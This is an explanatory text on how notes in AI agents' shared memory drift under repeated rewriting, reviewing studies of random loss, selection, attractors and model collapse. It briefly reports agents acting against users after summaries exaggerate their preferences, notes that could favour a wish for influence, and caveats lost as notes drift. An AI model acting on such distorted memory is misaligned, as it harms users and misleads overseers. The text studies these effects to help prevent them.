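One can measure a store's variety by the probability that two randomly chosen notes disagree about the claim. Each time a store of *N* notes is rewritten, two new notes have a 1 in *N* chance of being copies of the same old one, so variety is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* on average. It halves in about 13.5 rewrites with 20 notes and about 138 with 200.

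The relevant *N* is the number of notes a rewrite draws on, which may be much smaller than the number in the store. If each rewrite bases all 20 new notes on five that the instance happened to open, variety falls by a fifth each time and halves in about three rewrites.

The model is a useful baseline even though no instance copies notes this blindly. One reason is that its details matter less than one might expect. *How individuals change language* cites a result from population genetics showing that many different-looking models of inheritance produce the same distribution of family trees.

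### Pull as a form of mutation

Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, showed that when Bayesian learners pass on how often each variant of a word occurs, the result is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model. This connects the model to the Bayesian chains that end at the learners' prior.

An instance's prior can be treated as a set of imaginary notes. Suppose it counts as much as five notes, four of which list a busy server as the cause of the timeouts. The instance reads 20 real notes, 10 of which list the same cause. It estimates the share as (10 + 4) / (20 + 5), or 56%, and each new note it writes lists the server with that probability. On average, the share in the store moves a fifth of the way from 50% to the prior's 80%, with chance variation around that. If the prior has no weight, only the chance variation remains. The prior acts like genetic mutation that occurs more often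 in one direction than the other.

Random loss is easy to mistake for selection. The neutral model in *Words as alleles*, which gives no variant an advantage, reproduces the S-shaped curve by which new forms spread through a language, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. It also accounts for the relationship between how common a word is and how likely it is to die out. A phrase that spreads through a memory store along an S-shaped curve therefore needn't be better or more popular than the phrase it replaces. Blythe (2011) argues that researchers should use neutral copying as a null model for language change and rule it out before proposing another explanation.

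Systematic pull can be strong even if each rewrite looks faithful. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustration in which repeated summaries turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until an agent acts against what the user wanted. If every summariser exaggerates slightly, many independent stores will drift in the same direction.

A shared store may amplify a prior less than a single chain does. Dediu (2009) found that readers who sample a belief and readers who pick the most probable one no longer differ in populations more complex than one teacher and one learner, and that the results look more like those of samplers.

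### Selection

Suppose instances copy a note with the claim 1 + *s* times as often as a note without it. The expected share after one rewrite is then

*p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

With a 10% advantage (*s* = 0.1) and a starting share of 10%, the expected share rises to 10.9%. That is less than one percentage point, while chance moves the share by 6.7 points in a typical rewrite of 20 notes. A standard approximation for the probability that the claim eventually takes over is

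(1 − *e*^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*))

which comes to 34% for 20 notes. Instances favour the claim, yet it still vanishes in about two-thirds of runs. The table compares this with the other two causes for a claim that starts in 10% of notes. For pull, it assumes that a note without the claim gains it in 5% of copies and a note with the claim loses it in 1%.

| Cause | Store of 20 notes | Store of 200 notes |
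|---|---|---|
| Random loss alone | Claim takes over in 10% of runs | The same, but about ten times more slowly |
| Selection with a 10% advantage | Takes over in 34% of runs | Takes over in 98% of runs |
| Pull | Long-run share averages 83%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs | Averages 83%, with a standard deviation of 8 points |

A single run with a small store reveals little, because chance obscures the effects of both selection and pull. In a large store, an entry with even a slight advantage is nearly certain to prevail eventually.

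Technical choices often give some notes an advantage over others. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "selection regime" for whatever determines which candidate memories last long enough to affect later behaviour. It argues that every persistent memory has such a regime, even if nobody designed it. A limit on file size favours short notes, and a search tool favours notes with the right keywords. Selection could also favour notes that express particular values, such as a wish for influence, if instances copied them more often.

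*Organon* (2026) gives two examples from an agent that directs worker instances in searches for better solutions and passes memory on to them. On one task, the agent stored the last 2,000 characters of each worker's response, which favoured whatever workers wrote at the end. It switched to the first 6,000 characters after noticing that a short opening summary was more informative than a cut-off ending. On another task, workers wrote topic labels in a form that the extraction step missed, so a rule meant to favour novel topics ran on empty data until the agent noticed that its selection log contained no topics. The designers' intention for that rule was a poor guide to what the store was selecting for.

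### What carries over from public text

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies random loss and selection together on a much larger scale, where models write text, some of it gets published, and later models train on the published text. Riis uses "drift" as geneticists do, to mean only random loss.

Riis replaced language models with *n*-gram models, which can be solved exactly. They predict each word from the few words before it by counting how often each sequence has occurred. If *M* new words replace a fraction *α* of the text, a group of rare words with share *p* still has an expected share of *p* afterward, with variance *α*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*. When all the text is replaced, this is the Wright–Fisher model. For notes, the formula implies that rewriting five out of 20 adds a quarter as much variance as rewriting all 20, if the other 15 are typical of the store.

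Riis studies selection by comparing two rules for publishing text. Under the descriptive rule, models publish what the existing text already makes likely. The text then loses its longer-range patterns, until a model that looks several words ahead does no better than one that doesn't. Under a normative rule, text is selected for quality, correctness or novelty, and some of the longer-range patterns can persist indefinitely. Riis proves this for rules that make publication gradually more likely for better text, but not for every rule with a sharp cut-off.

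Riis also ran the process for ten generations on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Each generation produced 120,000 new words and punctuation marks. Without a filter, rare word combinations vanished and the text became more generic. A filter that kept continuations the model could extend by five more words made the text coherent for longer, but also more repetitive. Riis presents this as an illustration of the mathematics, not a test of it.

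The arithmetic of random loss applies to any finite set of copies, including a memory store. Keeping notes because they agree with most other notes resembles descriptive publication, and keeping them because their advice passed a test resembles normative publication. Even a good test can discard useful information. Riis points out that filtering for finished successes helps later learners imitate them but removes the failed attempts they would need for debugging. For example, a store that keeps only "rerunning worked" has lost the failures that could reveal a real bug.

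Other parts of the theory don't carry over. Riis fits a new model to each generation's text, so in the basic version, a word that disappears from the text also disappears from the model. An instance with frozen weights keeps its full vocabulary and general knowledge. It can reintroduce a standard explanation for timeouts that no surviving note mentions, but it can't recover a lost record that the tests timed out twice on a particular afternoon. A frozen model also remains fluent however bad its notes are. Its fixed preferences pull the text in particular directions, whereas in Riis's neutral case the expected share of each word stays constant.

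### Adding notes instead of replacing them

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality when successive models train on their predecessors' output. Early studies mostly replaced the old training data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write as many new stories as the original set contained, and trained a fresh model for the next generation. When new stories replaced old ones, error on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation. When they kept all the stories, error stayed level or fell.

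Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried ever larger sets made entirely of new stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. With models that generate pictures of faces, adding data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Later faces still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

Dohmatob and colleagues showed that, for a simple type of statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis and proved that error stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulate. The limit exists because fresh data make up only about 1/*i* of the total at generation *i*, so the new error from that generation enters with a weight of 1/*i*², and these weights have a finite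 sum.

The same series applies to random loss in a store. Suppose a store starts with 20 notes and each round adds 20 copies of notes picked at random from everything in it. Variety falls by about 3% in total, no matter how many rounds follow. If each round's copies replaced the old notes instead, variety would halve every 13.5 rounds.

Accumulation protects less completely against pull. If 5% of the copies made from cautious notes come out confident, and no confident note is copied as cautious, then in a store that starts with only cautious notes, only 0.6% of the notes are still cautious after 100 complete rewrites. If the store instead keeps all the old notes and adds 20 copies per round, 81% of its notes are still cautious after 100 rounds, though that share keeps slowly falling.

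Later work on retraining has found similar limits. According to *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), when each generation adds the same amount of data, error under accumulation eventually rises with every generation, levelling off at no more than about 2.6 times its starting value. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines a method that ranks variables by how useful they seem. If the generated data lean far enough in the wrong direction, the ranking under accumulation eventually becomes wrong and stays wrong, even though the original data remain in the set.

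*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result, that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and generated data unless the generated fraction shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that as little as 0.1% of generated data can halt a model's progress. Much of the apparent disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is about what counts as collapse, since a model can stop improving with more data without its error growing forever. *Position* (2025) stresses that under accumulation, error doesn't grow without limit even though the real share of the data falls towards zero, so a fixed proportion of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent runaway error.

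The main difference between a memory store and training data is that a model in training goes through all its data, while an instance has room for only some of the notes. Old notes can correct a drifting store only if instances read them. The closest case in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), which studies image models, is "accumulate-subsample", in which all the data remains available but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. In the store that adds 20 notes per round, the originals make up 2% of the notes after 50 rounds, and an instance that opens 20 notes at random has about a one in three chance of seeing any of them. The chance is lower if its search tool favours recent notes.

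### Inherited cooperation

Experiments with language models can show several of these causes at once. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game about generosity over ten generations. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, could give up some of its units. The other received twice that amount. The same two agents never met twice, so an agent could benefit from its generosity only through reputation. Donors saw how much the recipient had last given away and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved.

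After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' scores and strategies, which served as the inherited notes, and each wrote a modified one-sentence strategy. Over five runs per model, average wealth, which measures cooperation here, rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. In each model's best run, the average share that agents gave away grew by 4.35% per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o.

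Runs with the same model also differed widely. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave away 44% and 47% on average in those two runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three where it developed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group can't recover if it starts below some threshold. But even if the starting level had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting levels one time in ten.

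The design doesn't establish whether selection caused the rise in cooperation. In Claude's best run, the game favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run, which suggests selection. But new Claude agents were frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model tends to shift strategies in one direction when it rewrites them, cooperation could rise or fall without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, which they call a mutation bias, and propose testing for it by comparing the strategies that new agents write while the rest of the population stays fixed. Another test would be to let a random half of the agents survive.

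### A market with a neutral condition

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues added a control of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). In each run, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions on five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Agents earned money for answering. One market fined them for wrong answers, and the other charged for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents "with variation", and a new agent started with the result. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how the market worked, so no agent could plan around the rules.

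In the neutral condition, no money changed hands. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran every condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
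| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Random replacement in the neutral condition produced a rise about half as large as the rise from 37% to 94% under selection, perhaps because the model tends to add instructions to be careful when it rewrites a prompt. Without the neutral condition, one would probably credit selection with the whole rise. The neutral change may also have been chance, since it wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection and leave open whether it caused the rise in tokens under fines.

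The collapse in accuracy under token charges is the clearest evidence of selection, because it was opposite to the trend in the neutral runs. Replacement rates were also almost the same, at 1.99 agents per round under token charges and 2 in the neutral runs. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so rewriting had fewer chances to change its prompts. If the neutral trend was a real systematic pull, the comparison probably understates the effect of selection on accuracy.

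The market that charged for tokens didn't penalise wrong answers, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" survived. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. A memory store that favours short notes could lose caveats and reasons in the same way, even though nobody wants them lost.

The number of surviving founders also shows random loss, since even in the neutral condition about 13 of the 20 founding prompts left no descendants by the end. The experiment used one model and one artificial task, and the team chose some of the settings after a pilot, so these numbers don't show how fast a working store would change.

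### Notes that outlive their makers

The inherited text in both experiments was short, and a fixed procedure determined who received it. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a more open simulation, in which agents on a 50-by-50 grid look for food, exchange messages, reproduce and leave text objects called artifacts. A run can last 3,000 time steps. Each agent lives for at most 100 of them, but an artifact can last indefinitely. When an agent enters a cell with an artifact, the text appears in the agent's context, and the agent can then edit, move or destroy the artifact.

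Agents used the artifacts to record food locations, plans, shared guides and rules. In one run, an artifact from step 2603 contained an order for everyone to report to a certain location. Between steps 2664 and 2707, agents wrote calls for independence and free collaboration in other artifacts, and by step 2790 a new artifact contained a threat to destroy unauthorised collaborations. The dispute lasted longer than any agent could live, and it shows that inherited content doesn't have to move steadily in one direction.

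To find out what the artifacts contributed, the researchers ran an "inert" condition, in which agents could create artifacts but couldn't see any afterwards. Each condition had five runs. The inert populations survived for 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main condition, but produced fewer artifacts per agent (3.3 compared with 5.3). Their groups also showed the least division of labour and collective memory. When agents could read artifacts, the longest line of descent in each run averaged 175 steps of reuse or modification.

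The count of 175 is somewhat uncertain because a language model inferred which artifacts descended from which. The inert condition was also bound to produce shallow lineages, since its agents had nothing to build on. The comparison shows that access to earlier writing changed how agents behaved, but it doesn't separate selection from pull, because no condition kept inheritance while randomizing which artifacts agents encountered. In *TerraLingua*, an average of 41% of agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6% of agents outside, so location and group membership strongly affected which artifacts agents read.

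Instances with the same weights may write similar notes even if none of them reads the others' work. An inert condition, in which instances can't read the store, tests for this. If a phrase is just as common in that condition, inheritance isn't needed to explain it.

### A procedure for telling the causes apart

A developer can combine these controls into a test on copies of a real store.

1. Choose a feature that one can count in each note, such as advice to rerun failed tests. Prepare copies of the store in which 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of the notes have it. It helps to add a few meaningless markers that no instance has a reason to prefer. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) used made-up five-character labels in this way, shuffled their order in every interaction and gave no reward for any of them.
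2. Run each copy at least ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's chance choices. Use the same model, tasks and number of rewrites throughout.
3. Repeat all the runs with notes kept at random. Wherever an instance or a search tool would choose notes to keep or read, a program draws the same number by lot, and the usual model then rewrites them. The random 70% of passages that Guo and colleagues kept in their retraining experiment had the same purpose.
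4. Add a few runs in which instances write notes but can't read any.

The random-keeping runs show pull most clearly. If the average share stays near its starting value in all four groups, there is little pull. If it moves towards the same value from every start, the rewriting pulls towards that value. The copies that start at 0% are especially useful, because neither random loss nor selection can create a feature that no note contains. If the feature appears in these copies, it came from the model or the tasks.

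The difference between the ordinary runs and the runs that keep notes at random is roughly the effect of selection. It is only approximate because selection works on the variation that rewriting produces, so changing one also changes the other. Agreement between runs isn't enough to identify systematic pull, because selection can also make stores alike if they all contain the favoured note.

For random loss, one compares the scatter between runs with the Wright–Fisher prediction. After *t* rewrites, the variance of the share is

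*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*t*)

If a meaningless marker starts in 50% of 20 notes, random loss alone gives its share a standard deviation of 32 percentage points after ten rewrites. If the shares of such markers vary much more than this, the rewrites are probably drawing on fewer notes than the store contains.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed. With ten runs, the average share has a standard error of 10 points, so pull or selection must move it by about 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. With forty runs, a shift of about 10 points is enough. A larger store also reduces the scatter, but if the working store has 20 notes, a test with 200 would understate how much the working store's content depends on chance.

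## Measuring the pull on style, tone and topic

A note either contains the advice to rerun failed tests or doesn't, so one can count the notes that do. Style and tone change by degrees, and a note may be only slightly more cheerful or slightly longer than the one it replaces. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure the cumulative effect, using two numbers to describe an attractor. Its *position* is the score that texts move towards, and its *strength* is the share of the distance to that score that they cover.

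### Fitting a line to a set of chains

The method needs a program that scores texts for some property, such as positivity, and a set of starting texts with widely varying scores. Each text starts several chains, all with the same length and the same instructions. One then plots every chain's final score against its initial score and fits a straight line through the points:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

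The intercept *I* is the height of the line where the initial score is zero, and *s* is its slope. The strength of the attraction is 1 − *s*. It is 0 when the slope is 1, because texts that start far apart end equally far apart, and 1 when the slope is 0, because the starting text makes no difference to the ending.

The position is the score that the line leaves unchanged. If a text both starts and ends at *x*, then *x* = *I* + *s* × *x*, which gives

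position = *I* / (1 − *s*)

Suppose the fitted line has *I* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.6. The attractor is then at 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and has a strength of 0.4. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If a second set of instances continues from there for just as long, the text ends at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644. Its distance from the attractor falls from 0.4 to 0.24 and then to 0.144. The distance shrinks by a constant factor, as in the example of the 30-minute test run, but here the factor comes from data, without a theory about what the model expects.

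The line describes the change over a whole chain, which was 50 generations in Perez and colleagues' experiment. If the pull were equally strong in every generation, a strength of 0.4 over 50 generations would mean that each generation moves the text about 1% of the remaining distance to the attractor. Strengths from chains of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

Random loss alone doesn't change a text's expected score, so it gives a slope of 1 and a strength of 0. It does add scatter around the line.

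### Six models and three tasks

Perez and colleagues collected 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, the task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran six models on every text and task, with five random seeds for each combination, which made 1,800 chains. Programs scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, length and difficulty (an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs).

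One of the starting texts was an angry message to a former friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. When GPT-3.5 instances rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but without the insults. When they took inspiration from it, the chain ended with an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships. When they continued it, the last text was a tribute to a dear friend who had died.

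The other chains followed the same pattern. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, with a difference of 0.22 to 0.42 in strength. These tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, so the team also asked one model, Llama 3 8B, to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom meant stronger attraction for every property except length. Asking a model to write whatever future instances should know leaves much more open than asking it to tidy up old notes, which resembles rephrasing, so it would probably produce stronger attraction.

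Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. It soon fell to nearly zero, whereas the length of the starting text affected later texts for longer. The model and the task also affected where texts ended up. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

Part of this comes from *fine-tuning*, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the attractor for difficulty. It also made the attraction stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. Switching to a new model may therefore shift the style of old notes as well as the beliefs in them. In a test where two models took turns, the attractor often, but not always, lay between the attractors for each model alone.

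Testing only one rewrite can lead to choosing the wrong model. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one generation, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. The text's difficulty also changed little in the first rewrite but a great deal over later ones.

These models are all from 2023 or 2024, so the exact positions and strengths of their attractors are out of date. The method works with any model, and later studies have run the same kind of experiment on newer models, on the confidence and emotion of a text, and on conversations.

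### Why an attractor need not be a prior

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the fixed point of a repeated process. They don't call its position the model's prior, even though a chain ends at its readers' prior in the theory of iterated learning, because that theory is about a learner's belief. A score for positivity or length doesn't correspond to any particular belief. They also doubt that language models have priors in the sense that people do.

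Guo and colleagues, who retrained a model on its own text, interpret the end state of their chains as the model's implicit prior. They estimate that a chain covers 95% of the distance to this prior in 17 generations, and moves about half as fast if a filter keeps only the better passages. Their interpretation may be right for their experiment, but it doesn't help much in predicting where notes will end up. GPT-3.5 turned the same angry message into a polite farewell, an appeal for empathy or a tribute, depending on the task. Even if we say that each instruction gives the model a different prior, we would still have to measure the endpoint separately for each instruction.

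### Which details survive

A text can also change because some of its content drops out more easily than the rest. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT stories from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to summarise and shorten each story, then to summarise that summary, and then to summarise the result.

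ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. The share of details it kept was about 6 percentage points higher for those that fit gender stereotypes than for those that contradicted them. It favoured negative events over positive ones by 12 points, social information over other facts by 32, and warnings of danger by 52. For example, the claim that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles tended to outlast neutral facts in the same product description. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, such as a man taking an old woman's bag when he might be either helping or robbing her.

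Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the text was nearly stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield concluded that one round of summarising is enough to produce the biases. They used five chains per experiment and one version of ChatGPT from January 2023. They didn't vary the starting mixture of content, so their results show which details are more likely to survive a summary, but not whether different texts would end up alike.

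Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a much newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains from each starting text, each chain 100 generations long. Each instance received the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent.

One text was a 195-word news report, with 26 marked details, about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of the details survived, and the report shrank to about 50 words. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 generations. The city's name survived in every chain, and the result of the council's vote survived in 30% of them. Quotations and percentages vanished much sooner. Expressions of doubt had a half-life of one generation, and a memory note could lose a caveat such as "haven't looked at the code" just as fast.

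At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to present the message to a human reader. This didn't bring back the missing details, because the model no longer had access to them.

Details also compete for space. In another experiment, a text gave four arguments about a public controversy, two strong and two weak but valid. After 100 generations, the text had kept 25% of the strong arguments' key content and 14% of the weak arguments'. When each argument went down its own chain, the strong ones had little or no advantage. For example, an environmental argument for building apartments kept 34% of its content alone and 14% alongside the other three. Arguments for and against a policy survived about equally well, so the model wasn't simply favouring one political side. A consolidation job that merges hundreds of notes probably creates much more competition, and a minor but correct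 observation could easily be dropped.

The model also replaced attributions to people with general language. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a balanced text about data privacy with three perspectives, each introduced as something that some people think. On average, fewer than one of the three remained. Instead, the model increasingly wrote about frameworks, pillars and principles, often in numbered lists that the original didn't have. Only 59% of the final texts still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. In a memory store, a similar change would turn "one instance suspected the server" into "key factors in test reliability", and a later reader wouldn't know there was a suspicion to question.

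### Confidence and emotion

To test for an attractor in confidence, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners with the same facts but different degrees of certainty, from calling the claim speculative to calling it a mathematical fact. The texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 generations, all ten were close to 4.4.

The gap between the five more cautious texts and the five more confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. By Perez and colleagues' method, that is a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of 0.92. A reader would be unlikely to notice the remaining difference.

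In the four invented notes about payment tests, confidence only rises. Ghafouri and Ferrara's result suggests that a real chain might strengthen "may be the cause" but would soften a flat statement that the failures are harmless. Even so, a note from an instance that proved a failure harmless could end up sounding no more certain than a note from one that only guessed. The loss of the news report's expressions of doubt fits with this if the model drops the original qualifications and adds vague ones of its own.

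People may find it hard to spot such changes. About 200 participants per study read either an original text or one from the end of a chain. Those who read the later versions rated them as more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. Someone who reviews a memory store by reading it could also put too much trust in entries that have drifted.

Emotion changed in a less orderly way. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts about leaving a job, ranging from a flat announcement to one full of capital letters. A language model rated each post's emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

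| Post | Intensity at the start | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Extreme | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every post became calmer, but the strong one ended below the mild one. A straight line through these five pairs has a slope of 0.46 and puts the attractor at 0.54, which no text could reach because the scale starts at 1. The formula still produces a position and a strength, but a straight line describes this chain poorly.

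The intended reader also affected tone. In a separate set of posts, 96% of the anxious ones were still mainly anxious after 100 generations. After one more instruction, to share the message with a human reader, only 27% were still mainly anxious and 55% had become mainly hopeful. This change of audience shifted the tone far more than 100 generations of retelling had, so developers who measure drift should use the exact instruction that their agents get.

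ChatGPT retained bad news in 2023, while Gemini softened negative moods in 2026. The two findings are compatible, because a text can keep a bad event and describe it more calmly, and the tasks also differed. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that different models share the same tendencies.

### Checks on the line

The two numbers can be misleading without a look at the plotted points. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the positivity scores for each of the two Llama models ended up in two separate clusters. A single line gives only one position, which in such a case may lie between the clusters, where there are few texts.

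Scoring errors can produce a false attractor. A program will score two texts with the same tone somewhat differently if their wording differs. Suppose that rewriting never changes a text's tone, but a quarter of the variation in the starting scores comes from these differences in wording. The fitted slope will then be about 0.75 instead of 1, which the method treats as an attractor with a strength of 0.25. This false attractor always lies at the average score of the starting texts. A real attractor would stay in the same place if the experiment were repeated with a more positive set of texts, so one that moves with the average is false.

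The position of a weak attractor is also very uncertain. With *I* = 0.02 and a slope of 0.95, the formula gives 0.4. If the slope is really 0.97, it gives 0.67. Such data suggest that the texts hardly move, but don't show where they would eventually settle.

The formula for the position also assumes that a second run would affect texts in the same way as the first, even though the first starts with human writing and the second with a model's. If a model changes human writing a lot and its own writing very little, the texts will stop changing before they reach the predicted position. Perez and colleagues checked their method by predicting the results after 50 generations from the first ten, and judged by eye that the predictions were good. Running some chains for twice as long is a more direct check. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's news report, the number of surviving details fell quickly and then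 levelled off, so a constant rate of change would have been a bad assumption.

### Wording that goes back and forth

An attractor can be a cycle of texts as well as a single text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o mini, for example, alternated between calling a Senate rule a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" and calling it a "protection" against a majority "overpowering".

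The repetition score compares each paraphrase with the one from two rounds before. It is 1 minus the average number of edits needed to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length, so a score of 1 means perfect repetition. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, the lowest of the English results, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.83.

The cycle seems to occur because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model is already likely to use A's wording. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, including translation into another language and back. The cycle persisted when they raised the temperature, switched randomly between four prompts, or alternated between four models. When they showed the model both the current and previous versions and asked for something different from each, it produced a cycle of three versions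 instead of two.

Their procedure probably strengthened the cycles, because each round kept the most probable of ten candidates. Picking one at random weakened the effect. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that some chains of repeated rephrasing and translation settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones until the experiment ended. The temperature and the starting sentence affected which happened.

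A cycle in wording is mostly harmless in a memory store. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models with stronger cycles also tended to preserve the meaning better. But a monitoring tool that compares each version of a note only with the previous one will report constant change, even though the wording keeps returning to earlier versions. Also comparing each version with the one from two rewrites earlier solves this problem.

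Subject matter can converge in the same way as wording. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which one model drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the cycle repeated. All 700 chains, run at seven different temperatures, ended in one of 12 visual themes. The paper also cites Tacheny, who found that when an agent repeatedly reads its own output, some loops contract towards an attractor while others range more and more widely. Whether a loop contracts depends heavily on the prompt.

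### Copies of a model in conversation

The best-known case of converging topics comes from conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that copies talking freely to each other tended to end up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, opens with a sample: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of Claude's conversations with itself followed this course, from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to short, symbolic messages.

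One proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that each copy responds slightly more warmly than its partner did, and these increases add up over many turns. A small preference builds up in a similar way when successive instances reapply it to a note.

Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have characteristic endings. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of a model and some between different models. They then converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for that topic. In debates between copies, the different models' replies started in much the same region of this 384-dimensional space, then moved toward a different region for each model.

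Ko and Geiping's score is weak evidence that these regions are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's own endings, and they count anything above 1 as separation. But this ratio can never fall below 1, because distances between the two sets already include the spread within each. Two models with identical endings would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence, because they returned to similar regions with different random seeds. Models still moved to different regions when Ko and Geiping stopped assigning them opposing sides.

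Some models influenced their partners more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way from its own usual ending towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27%. Chance differences between runs inflate these percentages, so the contrast between the two models is more informative than either figure. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Partners of GPT-4o mini used more flattery. If several models write to one memory store, its style may likewise end up closer to the least adaptable model's style than to the average.

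When nobody assigned the copies a side, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposals rather than simply becoming more extreme. When the copies had assigned sides, some softened their positions, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested seven models for spiritual bliss. They ran five conversations per model, in which copies of the model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and without a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, which come from four different companies, reached the blissful phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

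A language model labeled the phases of each conversation, so the boundaries between phases are somewhat uncertain. All the conversations also began with the same greeting and invitation to explore, so they show that the state recurs, but not that conversations with other openings, such as a quarrel or a tax question, would reach it.

### From a conversation to a memory store

A conversation differs from a chain of notes in three ways that could matter. Each speaker normally has the whole conversation in its context, so a mood at message 20 still affects message 40 directly, whereas an instance that reads a store sees only what earlier writers chose to save. A compliment in a conversation also gets an immediate reply, which may be a warmer compliment, while the author of a note gets no reply. Finally, the instances in the bliss experiments had no task besides talking, but an agent that repairs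 software between reading and writing notes gets error messages, which are unlikely to reinforce a warm tone.

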